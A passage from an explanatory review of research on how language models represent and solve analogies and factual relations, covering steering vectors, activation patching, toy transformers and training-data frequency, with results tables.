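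To solve furnace:coal::stomach:?, the method first builds a vector for the relation between furnace and coal. It has trained vectors for 118 relations, including the 79 from SemEval that RelBERT was trained on. It inserts each one in turn after the word "furnace" and measures the probability the model then gives "coal". Relations that make "coal" likely get a high weight, and a small trained layer adjusts the weights for relations that overlap. The method then inserts the weighted sum of the vectors after "stomach".

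The next table shows accuracy before and after inserting the combined vector. The near and far analogies come from a set of 80 problems written by psychologists. In a near analogy, the two pairs come from similar subjects, as in furnace:coal::woodstove:wood. An answer counted as correct if the listed word was among the model's first five guesses, so the SAT scores can't be compared with the multiple-choice scores reported earlier.

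| Model | Near analogies | Far analogies | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, medium | 50.0% → 58.5% | 22.5% → 44.5% | 19.8% → 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 75.0% → 78.0% | 42.5% → 61.0% | 33.4% → 49.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.5% → 74.5% | 60.0% → 74.5% | 51.9% → 56.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 16.5 points on far analogies and 6.1 on the SAT. The paper's text gives larger SAT gains for GPT-2 and GPT-J than its table does. There are only 40 far analogies, so GPT-J's gain is about seven questions, but all four models improved.

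The vectors helped far analogies more than near ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that models can solve near analogies by association alone, for example by linking "woodstove" to "wood", and that steering a model towards the relation may suppress this shortcut. The gains on far analogies imply that the models contained useful information about the relation that they didn't use without steering.

### When a model knows both facts and still fails

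Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied this failure. They built analogies from Wikidata facts, such as Persuasion:Jane Austen::1984:George Orwell, and tested Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. To rule out missing facts as a cause of failure, they kept an analogy for each model only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". To exclude analogies that direct association could solve, they dropped any that the model solved from "1984 is to" alone, or with "Jane Austen" left out. For each model, they then took 500 analogies it got right and 500 it got wrong.

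They first blocked the final token from receiving information from one earlier word at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. By those layers, the hidden state at "Jane Austen" seems to hold most of what the model needs from the first pair.

To find out what these states contain, researchers copied them into a different prompt. The prompt gave examples of word pairs with their relation, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ended with "Persuasion is to" followed by the copied state, so the model would name the relation next. The states contained general information about each word whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was much easier to recover when it had.

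The new prompt weakens this comparison because it includes the other word of the pair. The model might infer "author of" from "Persuasion" and the facts about Jane Austen in the copied state, even if that state doesn't contain the relation. The gap between solved and failed cases is some evidence against this, since the facts about the words were present in both.

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the failures in two further experiments, using analogies about authors, composers and official languages. In the first, they replaced the example pair with one that had worked before for the same relation. In the second, they copied the hidden state of the second word ("Jane Austen") into the position of "as", the word that links the two pairs, in the cases that were still wrong.

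| Model | All errors fixed | Fixed by a better example pair | Remaining errors fixed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |

Even with a better example pair, more than 60% of the errors remained, so failing to extract the relation from the first pair can't be the whole problem. Copying the state then fixed a quarter to more than a third of the remaining errors, which suggests that the model often had the information but didn't apply it to the new pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with psychological research on people, who usually find it harder to discover the relation than to apply it. RoBERTa had much the same difficulty with the civil-service questions.

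The share fixed by copying is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. The copied state might also help by conveying only the type of answer. If "Jane Austen" leads the model to answer with a person, it could reach George Orwell simply because he is the person most associated with "1984". The filters excluded analogies that the model could solve by association alone, but it could still solve many of the remaining ones by combining association with the type of answer.

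### Analogy in a small transformer

Nobody can fully inspect a large model's training history. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training tiny transformers from scratch on invented facts. The facts were about 20 arbitrary symbols, split into two groups of ten. Every ordered pair of symbols in the first group had a relation label, normally drawn from 10,000 possible labels. The second group had the same pattern of labels, so if label 57 linked symbol 1 to symbol 2, it also linked their counterparts.

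The training data included these facts, chains of two facts, and statements matching a symbol with its counterpart. The researchers held back a tenth of the matching statements and tested whether the model could supply them. A held-back symbol and its counterpart never appear together in the training data, so the model can't rely on direct co-occurrence and has to use the fact that they play the same role in their groups.

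A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned this in three stages. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine facts into new chains, and only later matched the held-back symbols. This last ability didn't appear with only 100 labels or with 90% of the matching statements held back, and in some runs the model acquired it and then lost it. Moderate weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, made it appear sooner, while strong weight decay prevented it. Larger models weren't reliably better, although deeper ones recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

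The solution that the model found resembles the parallelogram. During training, the vectors of the two groups moved into similar arrangements. The symbol for "counterpart of" then collected the vector of the given symbol through attention and added its own:

counterpart ≈ symbol + offset

The two groups aligned before accuracy rose. Two counterparts appear with the same labels, so they share contexts, which the model turns into matching positions, much as static embeddings acquire offsets. With 10,000 labels and only 90 ordered pairs in each group, a label nearly always identifies one pair and its copy, which probably explains why the ability needs many labels.

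Minegishi and colleagues then gave Gemma 2 models a prompt that described two such groups of invented symbols. In the later layers, the hidden states of corresponding symbols moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. They describe most of this evidence as correlational. In their main experiments, the groups match perfectly and a special symbol marks the analogy, neither of which is true of natural analogies. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to match roles without direct co-occurrence, but not how often large models solve analogies between real words this way.

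### Word-pair frequency and linear form

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether the co-occurrence of real words helps explain why a model represents some relations linearly and others not. They could compare the OLMo models with their training text because the developers publish all of it. They took 24 factual relations from the collection by Hernandez and colleagues and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence, among about 2 trillion tokens. They then estimated W for each relation at eight points during training and measured causality, the success rate of edits.

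Causality correlated at 0.82 with a relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences, and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. Causality was usually over 90% once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

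W comes from eight pairs but also works for the others in the relation. Storing each pair separately would not explain this, and it would not require a linear form either. These points count against the memorisation view, although a sceptic could cite in its favour that the neatest representations belong to the facts whose words appeared together thousands of times in the training data.

The relation between stars and their constellations looks more like such a list. After five examples, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, so the model had learned most of these facts at a count far below the threshold, without putting them into a single linear form. Frequency seems to affect how a model stores a relation as well as whether it learns the facts. The thresholds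 are therefore better read as the amount of data a relation needs before it takes linear form.

The study can't confirm that reading, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would mean retraining large models on altered text, as Chiang and colleagues did with small static embeddings. Pairs that appear together often probably also appear in more varied sentences, and that variety could matter more than the count. On eight commonsense relations, such as the colours of fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because how often two words appear together is a poor measure of how often a text states such a fact. The averages also hide differences within a relation. Finding that W works as well for rare pairs as for common ones in the same relation would be much better evidence of a general pattern.

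Newer work suggests that the linear form may depend less on the relation than on the subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found the same wide spread in OLMo 3 7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers then estimated a map that involved no particular relation, using the model's derivatives on the neutral prompt "France is known for" and the same prompt for other countries. They did likewise for people, companies and other types. For each relation, they checked how highly this general map ranked the model's own answer.

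The ranking predicted faithfulness across 28 relations, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation remained after controlling for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared each answer. The general map also predicted faithfulness in six other models. Linear decoding seems to work best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, before the prompt names any relation.

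This fits the frequency result, since a word that often appears with "France" should become prominent in the hidden state for "France". It also weakens the case that W represents a relation, because part of W's success may come from picking up strong associations. But prominence alone isn't enough to pick the right answer. The general map put the correct capital among its top five words for only 42% of countries, while the map for capitals matched the model's first choice 87.5% of the time. Something specific to "capital of" must help select the capital from the other words the model associates with a country.

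Some of the differences between relations come from the test data. Like Hernandez and colleagues, Rohweder and colleagues compare only the first token of each answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well on this relation without identifying any particular university. Obscure actors can instead lower scores, because the model confuses them with better-known people who have the same surname.
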